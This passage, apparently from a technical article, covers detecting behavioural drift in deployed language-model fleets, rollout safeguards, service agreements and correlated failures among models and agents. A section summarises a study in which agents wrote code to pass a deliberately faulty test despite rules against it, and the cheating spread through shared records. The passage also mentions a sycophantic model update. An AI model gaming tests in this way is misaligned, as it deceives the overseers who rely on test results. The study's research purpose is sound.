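Comparisons with one shared baseline generally fail this condition. Suppose that each hour the shop compares the average length of a sample of replies with the average from a June sample of the same size. If the June average happens to lie two standard errors from the true one, which happens about 1 time in 20, every later test at the 5 per cent level has a 22 per cent chance of a false alarm. A low p-value in one hour then makes a low one in the next hour more likely, even though nothing has changed. Three results of 0.01 may be largely due to the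 same unlucky June sample.

Reusing one reference set for many comparisons is an old problem in statistics. *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023) equates it with comparing many treatments with one control group, which Charles Dunnett studied in 1955. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021), Bates, Candès and colleagues calculated the false-alarm rate when many new data points are compared with one reference set and the p-values are combined by Fisher's method, which multiplies them and assumes they are independent. With three new points for each reference point, a test meant to have a 5 per cent false-alarm rate had one of 20.5 per cent. The rate approaches 50 per cent as the number of new points per reference point grows. These figures are for single data points and don't carry over to samples of replies, but in both cases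 sharing a reference set makes the p-values dependent.

Vovk and Wang show that averaging e-values is valid however they depend on each other, but averaging does not accumulate evidence, since three e-values of five average only five. A better remedy is to make the baseline's error small. Li used the judge's original scores on all the anchors as the baseline, then drew anchors from that set to rescore. If an unchanged judge would repeat its scores, this baseline has no sampling error, so multiplying the e-values is valid. On the first dataset, the method raised false alarms on 3 per cent of unchanged streams and detected 97 per cent of the changes to the judge, after a median of 120 items for the largest change and 498 for the smallest. A version of Page's method calibrated on separate data also kept false alarms low, but detected the smallest change only 8 per cent of the time.

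In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) reuse one reference set, and their proof that false alarms are controlled holds only in the limit as that set grows. In their tests, 30 items were enough, but they compared those 30 with one new item at a time, so the baseline was much less noisy than the new data. The baseline doesn't have this advantage when both samples are the same size.

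Their monitor also adapts what it tests for as data arrive. At each step it uses past data to estimate how the stream may have changed, then checks whether the next item fits that estimate better than the reference set does. In one test, the share of restaurant reviews mentioning ambience rose from 52 to 88 per cent. A language model proposed yes-or-no questions about the reviews, soon including ambience, and the monitor detected the change faster than those with fixed measures. The team also tested it on clinical notes drafted by an AI system at the University of California, San Francisco, before and after a known model update. The monitor detected the update, and its questions showed that clinicians were now doing less restructuring of the drafts and less cutting of redundant text. Many of the rheumatologists said that the notes had improved, so an alarm may well indicate a change for the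 better.

### Stability Monitor

The system that Leshin and colleagues built, Stability Monitor, applies these ideas to live endpoints. It makes 800 requests with a fixed set of prompts, asking for only a few tokens each time, and converts every reply into an embedding. The resulting sets of embeddings, one for each prompt, form a fingerprint of the endpoint. To compare two fingerprints, it calculates the energy distance for each prompt and adds up the results:

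energy distance = 2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

Here X and X′ are embeddings of replies from one fingerprint, Y and Y′ are embeddings from the other, and ‖X − Y‖ is the distance between two embeddings. The formula subtracts the average distances within the fingerprints from the average distance between them. The result is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

For a simple case, suppose each embedding is replaced with 0 if the reply opens with a brace and 1 if it opens with "Sure". In June every reply is 0, and in July 20 per cent are 1. The average distance between a June reply and a July reply is 0.2. The average distance between two replies is 0 within June and 0.32 within July, which is the chance that two July replies differ. The energy distance is twice the between-month average minus the two within-month averages, or 0.4 − 0 − 0.32 = 0.08, the same as the MMD for this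 example.

The system takes a baseline fingerprint of an endpoint, then takes another every few hours and compares it with the baseline using a permutation test. It combines all the p-values so far using e-values. When the evidence passes a threshold, the system records a change event and makes the latest fingerprint the new baseline. A public website, Stability Arena, displays the stable periods between these events.

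Leshin and colleagues validated the system on models they ran themselves, with a fingerprint every hour. After a few fingerprints they made one of five kinds of change:

| Change | Example | Fingerprints until detection |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Qwen to Llama | 1 |
| Model version | Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B | 1 |
| Inference software | vLLM to Transformers | 1 |
| Number format | Qwen2.5-14B from bf16 to eight-bit integers | 1 |
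| Temperature | 0.7 to 0.6 | 18 |

Each change produced exactly one event, with none before or after it. The temperature change was small, but evidence accumulated over 18 hours was enough to detect it. At one fingerprint every four hours, detection would have taken three days.

The statistical guarantee is less certain. All the p-values between two events are computed against the same baseline, which is no larger than the fingerprints compared with it, so multiplying the e-values derived from them would not be strictly valid. Leshin and colleagues do not publish their formula for e-values, their threshold or a measured false-alarm rate. The quiet periods in the validation suggest that false alarms are not common, but those periods were short.

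On live services, the system found large differences between hosts of Moonshot's Kimi K2 0905. In November 2025, Moonshot's own endpoint had no change events, while nearly every fingerprint at DeepInfra triggered one. DeepInfra still did well with the same model in Moonshot's test that month, so frequent change events don't necessarily mean poor quality. A host that keeps moving requests between different kinds of machine could cause constant events without noticeably harming its customers.

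Over two days that month, each host's fingerprints were also closer to one another than to any other host's. A customer could use this to identify which of several known hosts is answering. For a model with many hosts, the system also measures how far each host is from all the others combined and divides that by the median distance. A ratio of 2 means a host is twice as far from the rest as is typical.

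### Slow drift and a fixed reference

A baseline that moves with the system can hide a slow change. Suppose the share of replies that the parser rejects starts at 1 per cent and rises by half a percentage point every week. If the operator compares 1,000 replies each week with 1,000 from the week before, the expected difference is never more than about one standard error, so it looks like noise. After a year the parser rejects 27 per cent of replies, yet no single comparison has shown a clear change. If the operator had kept the original 1,000 replies as the reference, the difference would have reached about three standard errors by the fourth week.

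The hourly logprob study by Chauvin and colleagues used a moving baseline, comparing each day with the one before. This suited their aim of counting sudden changes, but a shift spread over two months would barely have shown in the daily comparisons. Stability Monitor is less likely to miss a gradual shift because it keeps the same baseline until it detects a change. But it then automatically adopts the new behaviour as its baseline, so over a series of detected changes an endpoint could move far from its original behaviour.

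To fix this, the shop can keep a second, fixed baseline made up of the replies and scores of a version it has checked and approved. It can compare every later version with this baseline and replace it only when someone has approved a new version. This comparison measures the total change since the last approval, and the recent baseline helps to date a change.

A fixed limit on errors has the same effect. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) describes a test that raises an alarm when the error rate since deployment is clearly above the original rate plus a tolerance. It allows for uncertainty in both rates, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level the operator chooses. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses the same kind of limit:

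R̄ₜ > R₀ + ε

Here R̄ₜ is the average error over the whole period so far, R₀ is the error rate under normal conditions and ε is the tolerance.

An average over the whole period reacts slowly to a change after a long good record. If the shop's assistant makes errors on 20 per cent of 9,000 emails and then on 30 per cent of later ones, the average takes about 3,900 more emails to exceed 23 per cent. The 2021 paper proposes starting a new test at every point in time and raising an alarm when any test raises one. Like CUSUM, this limits how often false alarms occur rather than the chance of ever having one.

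A single overall limit can also miss a fault that affects only part of the work. Li set a separate limit for each topic and quality criterion, 0.05 below its normal score. A monitor that pooled all the topics could not detect a mild decline confined to one topic, however many replies the expensive judge scored, but the separate monitors could.

### How many requests a fault can reach

No monitor detects a fault instantly, so operators also have to limit the harm done in the meantime. A simple upper bound on the number of affected requests is

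exposure ≤ s × N × (D + R)

Here, s is the largest share of requests that the fault affects, N is the number of requests per hour, D is the hours until detection, and R is the hours from detection to completed rollback (the return to an earlier version). If N varies, the bound must use the highest value of N.

Suppose a provider receives 100,000 requests an hour, and a new version spoils 10 per cent of its replies. The provider takes 18 hours to detect the fault and another two to roll back the version. In that time, the fault affects up to 200,000 requests if the new version handles all the traffic, or up to 2,000 if it handles 1 per cent.

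Anthropic's routing fault in August 2025 shows why s must be the largest share. If traffic had been steady, one full day at the fault's peak of 16 per cent would have affected more than four-fifths as many requests as the previous 24 days at 0.8 per cent. The bound also counts requests rather than users, and the fault affected a much larger share of Claude Code's users than of requests.

### Small releases, soak periods, margins and rollback

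In a staged release, the provider sends a small share of traffic to the new version and increases it step by step. This limits the share of traffic exposed to a fault before it is detected. It works well when detection takes a fixed amount of time, for example because a monitor runs once a day or users need a few days to complain.

A small initial release helps much less with a subtle fault that shows up only in statistics from live traffic, because it also produces evidence more slowly. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 emails a day and gives 5 per cent of them to a new version that is right 77 per cent of the time instead of 80. With the old version handling the rest, the sample-size formula gives about 1,600 emails for the new version. Collecting them takes 32 days, during which the new version makes about 48 extra wrong decisions. A full release would supply those 1,600 emails in under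 two days, with the same 48 extra wrong decisions if the shop had enough records from the old version for comparison. Running saved emails through the new version before release avoids this harm, since no customer receives the replies.

A soak period is the minimum time a version must run at one stage before moving to the next. It has to be longer than the time needed to notice a fault. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update reached all users about two days before the company first acted to correct it, so changing the rollout speed within the first day would have made little difference. A soak period should also cover the conditions in which faults appear. A one-day soak includes the busiest hour, but it would have missed the Claude Code bug if nobody in the first group had resumed an idle session.

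The number of replies in a soak period determines how common a fault could be and still go unseen. If 5,000 independent replies contain no instance of a fault the shop would recognise, then at 95 per cent confidence the fault affects no more than about 3 in 5,000 replies (0.06 per cent). This limit applies only to traffic like that in the test and to faults the shop checks for.

An acceptance margin is the largest loss of quality the operator will tolerate in a new version. The operator should measure that loss against the fixed reference. If each release may be 1 point worse than the one before, ten releases can lose 10 points without breaking the rule. If every release must be within 1 point of the approved version, the total loss stays within 1 point, apart from measurement error and changes in behaviour that the tests don't cover.

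Rollback limits R if the operator has kept the old weights, prompts, settings and software and has practised restoring them. Even so, restoring the earlier GPT-4o took OpenAI about a day. Shop owners who depend on a hosted model can restore their own prompt, and can return to a pinned version while the provider still offers it, but they can't undo a change to the provider's servers. Rollback also can't recover a refund that the assistant has already paid out.

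### Measuring the detector

Operators know less about D than about any other term in the bound, because the starting time of a real fault is seldom recorded. Gaikwad (2026), in *Benchmarking Terminology for Output Behavior Fault Detection*, proposes terms for measuring D by deliberately introducing faults in a test environment. The document is the first version of an Internet-Draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It is a work in progress, not a standard, and expires on February 12, 2027. The companion document meant to specify the test procedures does not exist yet.

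Gaikwad defines detection latency as the time from the start of a fault to the signal that reports it, and detection coverage as the share of introduced faults that the monitor detects. Both depend on the size of the fault, so the draft adds a detection threshold magnitude, the smallest fault size at which coverage reaches a stated level. It also requires testers to report false detections together with latency, because lowering a monitor's alert threshold makes it faster but can cause more false detections. A fault may begin at full strength (a step), grow steadily (a ramp) or come and go (intermittent).

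Leshin and colleagues tested only step faults in their validation. All five kinds of change were detected, four within about an hour and the temperature change in 18 hours. They did not measure the rate of false detections over a long baseline, or the detection latency for ramps and intermittent faults.

Coverage can matter more than speed. Suppose a monitor catches 80 per cent of faults in 6 hours, and customers' complaints reveal the rest after 14 days. The average delay is

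0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 336 = 72 hours

Cutting the monitor's own delay from 6 hours to 1 lowers the average only to 68 hours, while raising its coverage to 90 per cent lowers the average to 39 hours.

Results also depend on where in the system the monitor captures requests and replies. A monitor at the provider's endpoint misses faults in the product around the model, such as those in Claude Code, so the shop should also monitor the records that reach its parser.

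### What regulators ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. Mondaq's *Monitoring AI Systems in Production*, a legal commentary, describes these "post-market monitoring" rules as binding, but notes that there are no validated methods or agreed metrics for this monitoring.

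It bases that judgement on the 2026 report by Rao and colleagues for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which imposes no requirements of its own. The report divides monitoring into six areas: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure gives consistent service, how people interact with it, its security, its compliance with rules, and its large-scale effects on society. Behavioural drift belongs mainly to the first area, where the report lists detecting drift and choosing baselines and thresholds among the unsolved problems. Differences between replicas also concern the second area, where the main obstacle is that logs are scattered across many machines. Participants in the report's workshops wanted set thresholds that would trigger a review or a correction, but one said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

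## How drift and incoherence affect the reliability of a fleet

Fleet reliability is the probability that a user's whole task succeeds, whichever replicas handle it. The shop's task is complete when the right refund has gone out, so a reply fails if its decision is wrong or if the parser rejects it. For a task that needs one request, fleet reliability is

F(t) = Σᵣ w(r, t) × s(r, t)

where w is again replica r's share of the traffic and s is its success rate. Drift changes s over time, incoherence between replicas makes s differ from one to the next, and routing changes w. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability figure needs a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions and evidence from the system as deployed, which expires once those conditions materially change.

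### What service agreements promise

Providers promise something much narrower. Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement* commits to 99.5 per cent monthly uptime for most models. It counts downtime only when more than 5 per cent of valid requests return a server error code for at least five minutes in a row, so a steady failure rate of one request in 25 all month would still count as 100 per cent uptime. Customers who reserve capacity for certain models also get a speed target, but neither target depends on what the replies contain.

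Amazon measures availability more finely, averaging the percentage of error-free requests across five-minute intervals. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023) grants credits when the monthly figure is below 99.9 per cent, but it too counts only requests that return a 500 error code as errors. According to Anthropic's *Service tiers*, the standard tier has "best-effort availability", and a priority tier that the company no longer sells has a target of 99.5 per cent. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) puts the Claude API's actual availability at about 99.05 per cent over the 90 days to late April 2026, or roughly 20 hours of disruption.

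Wrong answers can still reduce the shop's reliability more than outages do. If a service is available 99.5 per cent of the time and gets 90 per cent of decisions right, its reliability is 0.995 × 0.90, or 89.6 per cent. Perfect uptime would add less than half a point. A fall in correct decisions from 90 to 87 per cent would lower reliability by about 3 points without affecting uptime, and the shop would get no error code to prompt a retry.

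### Where the variation comes from

A fleet's test scores can vary between repeats on one replica, between replicas and over time. To separate these sources, a provider can run the same saved emails M times on each of R replicas on each of D days. If the effects are independent, the total variance is a sum:

σ²(total) = σ²(repeats) + σ²(replicas) + σ²(days) + σ²(replica-day)

The last term covers replicas that do unusually well or badly on particular days, for example when one type of server receives a wrong configuration. The approach comes from generalizability theory, a statistical framework for judging how much a test score depends on the test conditions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) applies it to AI agents.

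The estimates need a correction because an average over a few repeats still contains noise. If the replicas' true scores have variance τ² and repeats have variance σ², the replicas' averages over M repeats have variance τ² + σ²/M. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) uses this relation to separate real differences between automatically improved agents from noise in their evaluation. The table extends it to replicas and days, using invented figures for ten replicas, ten days and five repeats. Variances are in squared percentage points.

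| Source | Estimate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats | s² | 9.0 |
| Replica-day | V_RD − s²/M | 2.8 − 9/5 = 1.0 |
| Replicas | V_R − V_RD/D | 4.28 − 2.8/10 = 4.0 |
| Days | V_D − V_RD/R | 1.28 − 2.8/10 = 1.0 |

Here s² is the average variance between repeats on the same replica and day. V_R is the variance of the replicas' averages, and V_D is the variance of the days' averages. V_RD is the variance among the averages for each replica on each day after subtracting the replica and day effects. An estimate can be negative by chance, as happened for 9 of 117 configurations in *The Resolution Hypothesis*. The usual practice is to report a negative estimate as zero.

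In the example, repeats account for 60 per cent of the variance and replicas for 27 per cent. Averaging several attempts would reduce the variance from repeats, but engineers would have to find and correct the differences between machines to remove the variance from replicas. A large variance between days would point to updates or changing load. The formula does not distinguish a steady decline from random daily fluctuations of the same size, so the provider should also plot the daily averages.

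The same figures show how many repeats it takes to rank replicas. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of variance in single runs that reflects real differences, and the Spearman–Brown formula for the reliability of an average over k runs:

reliability = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Without the two terms that involve days, ρ is 4/13, or 0.31. Nine repeats would raise the reliability to 0.8. Customers seldom know which replica answered, so they can compare only hosts, and differences among each host's replicas then look like variation between repeats.

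### A faulty pool inside a good average

Suppose every replica in a fleet succeeds on 90 per cent of requests, and then one pool (a group of similar replicas) falls to 60 per cent. If the pool handles 5 per cent of the traffic, fleet reliability falls by 0.05 × 30, or 1.5 percentage points. With the usual false-alarm rate of 5 per cent and a power of 80 per cent, detecting the drop in the fleet average takes about 6,700 trials before the change and 6,700 after. Detecting it within the pool takes about 30 before and 30 after.

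Splitting the variance of individual pass-or-fail results would not reveal the fault clearly either. Differences between pools account for only 4 per cent of the total variance (0.05 × 0.95 × 0.3² = 0.0043), even though users of the faulty pool now see four times as many failures. The provider therefore needs a separate success rate for each pool.

Dividing the 5 per cent false-alarm rate among 20 pools raises the requirement to about 55 trials per pool on each side. That makes 1,100 trials per side, still about a sixth of the number needed for the overall average.

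This works only if the logs identify the pool behind each reply. Public figures may be much less specific. OpenAI (2025) reports availability on its status page as an aggregate over all tiers, models and error types, and warns that individual customers' availability may differ. Under Google's definition, downtime requires an error rate above 5 per cent, so a pool with 5 per cent of a customer's traffic could return nothing but error codes without causing any downtime.

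### How routing distributes a fault

The same fault rate can mean a minor nuisance for many users or a useless service for a few. Suppose a fault spoils 0.8 per cent of replies, the share of Sonnet 4 requests that Anthropic initially misrouted in August 2025, and each user sends 50 requests. If the load balancer chooses a replica independently each time, the share of users who get at least one faulty reply is

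1 − 0.992⁵⁰ = 0.33

If routing is fully sticky, each user stays on one replica, so 0.8 per cent of users get only faulty replies and the rest get none. The table also includes a load balancer that chooses a new replica every ten requests.

| Routing | Users affected | Faulty replies per affected user | Users with 50 good replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| New choice for each request | 33% | 1.2 | 67% |
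| New choice every 10 requests | 3.9% | about 10 | 96.1% |
| Fully sticky | 0.8% | 50 | 99.2% |

All three produce an average of 0.4 faulty replies per user. If the 50 requests are steps in one task and a single faulty reply ruins it, sticky routing makes the fleet much more reliable. If they are separate questions, independent routing spreads the faulty replies across more users, and a user who tries again will probably reach a working replica. A provider can get both advantages by keeping each task on one replica but sending retries to another.

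Routing also affects monitoring. A tester who sends 50 requests from one account has a 33 per cent chance of encountering the fault under independent routing, but only a 0.8 per cent chance under fully sticky routing. More requests from the same account would not help under fully sticky routing, so the tester needs several accounts or a way to request a different replica.

### Errors over many steps

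If a task has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the task succeeds with probability pⁿ. For 100 steps, that is 37 per cent when p is 0.99 and 13 per cent when p is 0.98, so lowering p by one percentage point reduces the number of completed tasks by nearly two-thirds. Detecting this drop takes about 2,300 graded steps on each side of the comparison, or about 50 whole tasks. Those 50 tasks contain 5,000 steps, but the operator has to check only the 50 final results.

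If an agent repairs half its failed steps, the success rates rise to 61 and 37 per cent. The rates can also fall, because an early deviation may make later steps harder. Leshin and colleagues warn that small variations early in an agent's work can grow into large differences by the end.

Pan and colleagues advise against multiplying the reliabilities of components unless there is evidence that they fail independently. For example, if 100 steps each succeed 99 per cent of the time, 99 per cent of tasks succeed when all the steps fail in the same 1 per cent of runs, but none succeed when each step fails in a different 1 per cent. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) state in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* that, without information about how failures coincide, the guaranteed success rate of m steps is zero whenever their average reliability is below 1 − 1/m.

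They address this by measuring how often the stages succeed together and calculating the lowest overall reliability consistent with those measurements. For one four-stage system, increasing the number of measured quantities from ten to fourteen raised this lower bound from 25 to 41 per cent. The bound is conservative, but it does not depend on an untested assumption that the stages are independent.

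How agents are connected also affects reliability. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 29,000 runs in which researchers introduced faults into messages between agents. The success rate under these faults was 53 per cent for agents in a flat network, but about 3 per cent for agents in a sequence or a hierarchy. In the flat network, the correct information could arrive by other paths. In the same experiment, 21 per cent of failures gave no immediate sign.

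### Whether an agent succeeds every time

Two common measures describe repeated attempts at a task. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

A tester calculates pass@k and pass^k for each task and averages each measure over all tasks. Assistant A in the earlier voting example, which always failed on the same 30 per cent of emails, scores 70 per cent on both measures for any k. Assistant B, which had a 30 per cent chance of failing on any email, has a pass@5 of 99.8 per cent but a pass^5 of only 17 per cent. Pass^k is closer to what the shop needs, because the shop acts on each reply without checking it.

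Rabanser and colleagues measured the consistency of 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks five times, with the temperature at zero where the settings allowed. Consistency of outcomes remained low, and agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on all five attempts. They tended to choose similar kinds of action on each attempt but in a different order.

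Rabanser and colleagues also scored robustness and the accuracy of the agents' confidence in their own work. Combined reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the general tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many were sensitive to rewording of their instructions. The study used one harness for each set of tasks, and another might have given different results.

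A model's average score can be stable while its results on individual tasks vary. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the coding model GLM-5.1 five times on the same benchmark. Its overall score averaged 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.94, but of the 32 test cases, it passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. A model's best score can also overstate its reliability. On an expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), Opus and Qwen models had the same best score of 0.80 over three runs, but Qwen could not reproduce its result.

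### One cause, many failures

Provider and customer alike may count on failures being scattered. If 1,000 agents each fail at a task with probability 1 per cent, the average number of failures is 10. When failures are independent, the standard deviation is about 3, so more than 20 failures would be rare. If every pair of agents has a correlation of ρ between their failures, the variance includes the same design effect as for paraphrases of one question:

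N × p(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

With N = 1,000, p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.05, the standard deviation rises from about 3 to 22. The average is still 10, but the failures come in bursts. For example, there could be five or six failures on 24 days out of 25 and about 119 on the other day. A team that can review 20 failed tasks a day would have time to spare on most days but would occasionally be overwhelmed.

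With a correlation of ρ = 0.05 between agents' failures, the failure rate of 1,000 agents varies as much as that of about 20 independent agents. Adding more agents barely reduces this variation, because the equivalent number of independent agents cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 20.

An operator can check for such clustering by dividing the observed variance of failure counts by the variance expected without it. The ratio is about 1 for independent failures and 51 in the example. Pan and colleagues did a similar calculation for self-driving cars that left autonomous mode during road tests, and found ratios from 1.09 to 2.99 for four companies. Waymo's ratio was 2.03. Its cars appeared to be leaving autonomous mode less often over time, but the trend was no longer distinguishable from zero once the uncertainty estimate allowed for clustering.

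### Whether different models fail together

Agents that share a model also share its weaknesses. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this in 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another and a program scored the results. When both agents ran the same Mistral model, both failed in 90.0 per cent of the missions where at least one failed. If two agents with this much overlap each failed 10 per cent of the time, and the second served as a backup for the first, both would fail in about 9.5 per cent of cases, compared with 1 per cent for independent failures.

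Giving the second agent a different model significantly reduced the overlap, both in this arrangement and in two others. Using a different model from another company did not reduce it significantly further. The handoff may have caused some of the shared failures, since the second agent depended on the first, but it doesn't explain why changing the model helped.

Earlier evidence also suggests that models with different names can make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of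 the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

Models from the same company, with the same architecture or of similar size agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these similarities. Errors in the answer key could explain part of this, because good models would agree on a correct answer that the key marked wrong. The models are now old. The measure also covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it can't be used as ρ in the formula for a fleet.

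Newer work suggests how to choose models that complement each other. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared 38 models by how well their outputs compress together, after correcting for the mix of characters in those outputs. This measure predicted shared failures on ten benchmarks better than differences in meaning and ability alone. When groups of models chosen with this measure answered by majority vote, they gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones.

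Mixing models reduces failures, but by less than it would if the models failed independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a review of AI systems that build and test software, cites one experiment in which a vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In another, combining models gave less than half the improvement that independent failures would have produced. The choice of models mattered far more than the prompts or programming language.

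Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, include both shared failures and mistakes by the program that counts the votes. If that program fails with probability v and a majority of the agents fail with probability Φ, then

system failure = v + (1 − v) × Φ

Suppose three agents each fail 10 per cent of the time, and a program takes a majority vote of their answers. If the agents fail independently, at least two fail in 2.8 per cent of cases. If half of each agent's failures come from a cause that makes all three fail together, the figure is 5.8 per cent. If the voting program also fails, independently of the agents, 5 per cent of the time, the system fails in 10.5 per cent of cases, which is slightly worse than one agent.

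In their own test, three models read chemical hazard codes from official web pages. On substances with several codes, GPT-5-mini failed in none of 70 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 7 of 69 and a small Qwen model in 30 of 70. The majority vote failed in one of 70. Voting protected the system from its weakest model but did not clearly beat the best one. The study covered only nine substances, too few to settle that comparison.

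### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also fail together because they read each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The rules forbade bypassing tests and required agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to satisfy the faulty test anyway.

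Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated in 7 per cent of cases when working alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the teams' instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

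Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent. Agents may therefore copy a cheat both because they take its acceptance as permission and because they learn from the record a method that works.

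The effect of a warning depended heavily on its timing. After an honest agent warned the team, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, but 82 per cent did if the record showed it as accepted. Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before it is accepted.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and no submission carried a label. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three further rounds, but only to 12 per cent where honest agents posted warnings. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. These network results are weaker evidence of cause than the experiments that changed only the record, because neighbours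 can influence each other in both directions.

The habit of cheating did not always last. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were closer, at 39 and 32 per cent. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

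The weights stayed fixed, so testing each agent alone or monitoring its endpoint would not have revealed the problem. The results do not establish how often such outbreaks begin in deployed fleets, because they come from one kind of task and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Models also differed in how often they cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid notes that another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

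### Mixed and uniform fleets

Using several kinds of chip limits how far one fault can spread, but does not necessarily reduce the average harm. Suppose each chip platform has a 2 per cent chance per month of a fault that spoils all its replies. A fleet that runs on one platform has a 2 per cent chance of total failure. If four platforms share the traffic equally and fail independently, the chance of at least one fault rises to 7.8 per cent, but a single fault affects only a quarter of requests. The average share of spoiled requests is 2 per cent in both fleets. If the extra maintenance raises each platform's risk to 3 per cent, the mixed fleet is worse on average, though total failure is still far less likely.

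Variety in a fleet can limit the reach of some faults and make others possible, and Anthropic's faults in 2025 included examples of both. A wrong TPU configuration did not affect customers on Amazon's and Google's cloud services. In another fault, requests went to the wrong type of server, which was possible only because the fleet had more than one type. Shared software can also spread a fault across separate hardware, since a bad prompt or a faulty router affects every chip that depends on it.

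A more varied fleet also needs more testing. Three kinds of chip, three versions of the serving software and four models make 36 combinations. Checking the others against one approved combination takes 35 comparisons, while checking every pair would take 630. A provider can reduce the testing by using fewer software versions or by keeping some models on one kind of chip.

If a shop uses a second model to check the first one's refund decisions, the second may catch errors that a copy of the first would repeat. If a router instead divides customers between the two models, neither checks the other, and two customers with the same claim may receive different decisions. The shop would do better to use one approved model for similar claims and a different one to check the expensive or doubtful cases.

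A second host is usually more valuable as a standby than as an equal share of the fleet. Suppose two hosts are each available 99.05 per cent of the time, but the main host is right in 90 per cent of its replies and the second in only 85 per cent. The main host alone gives a reliability of 89.1 per cent. Using the second host only during the main host's outages raises this to 89.9 per cent if the two hosts' outages are independent. Splitting the traffic equally, with each host covering the other's outages, gives only 87.5 per cent. The standby still needs regular test requests, because otherwise the shop might not discover that the standby has drifted until the main host is down.
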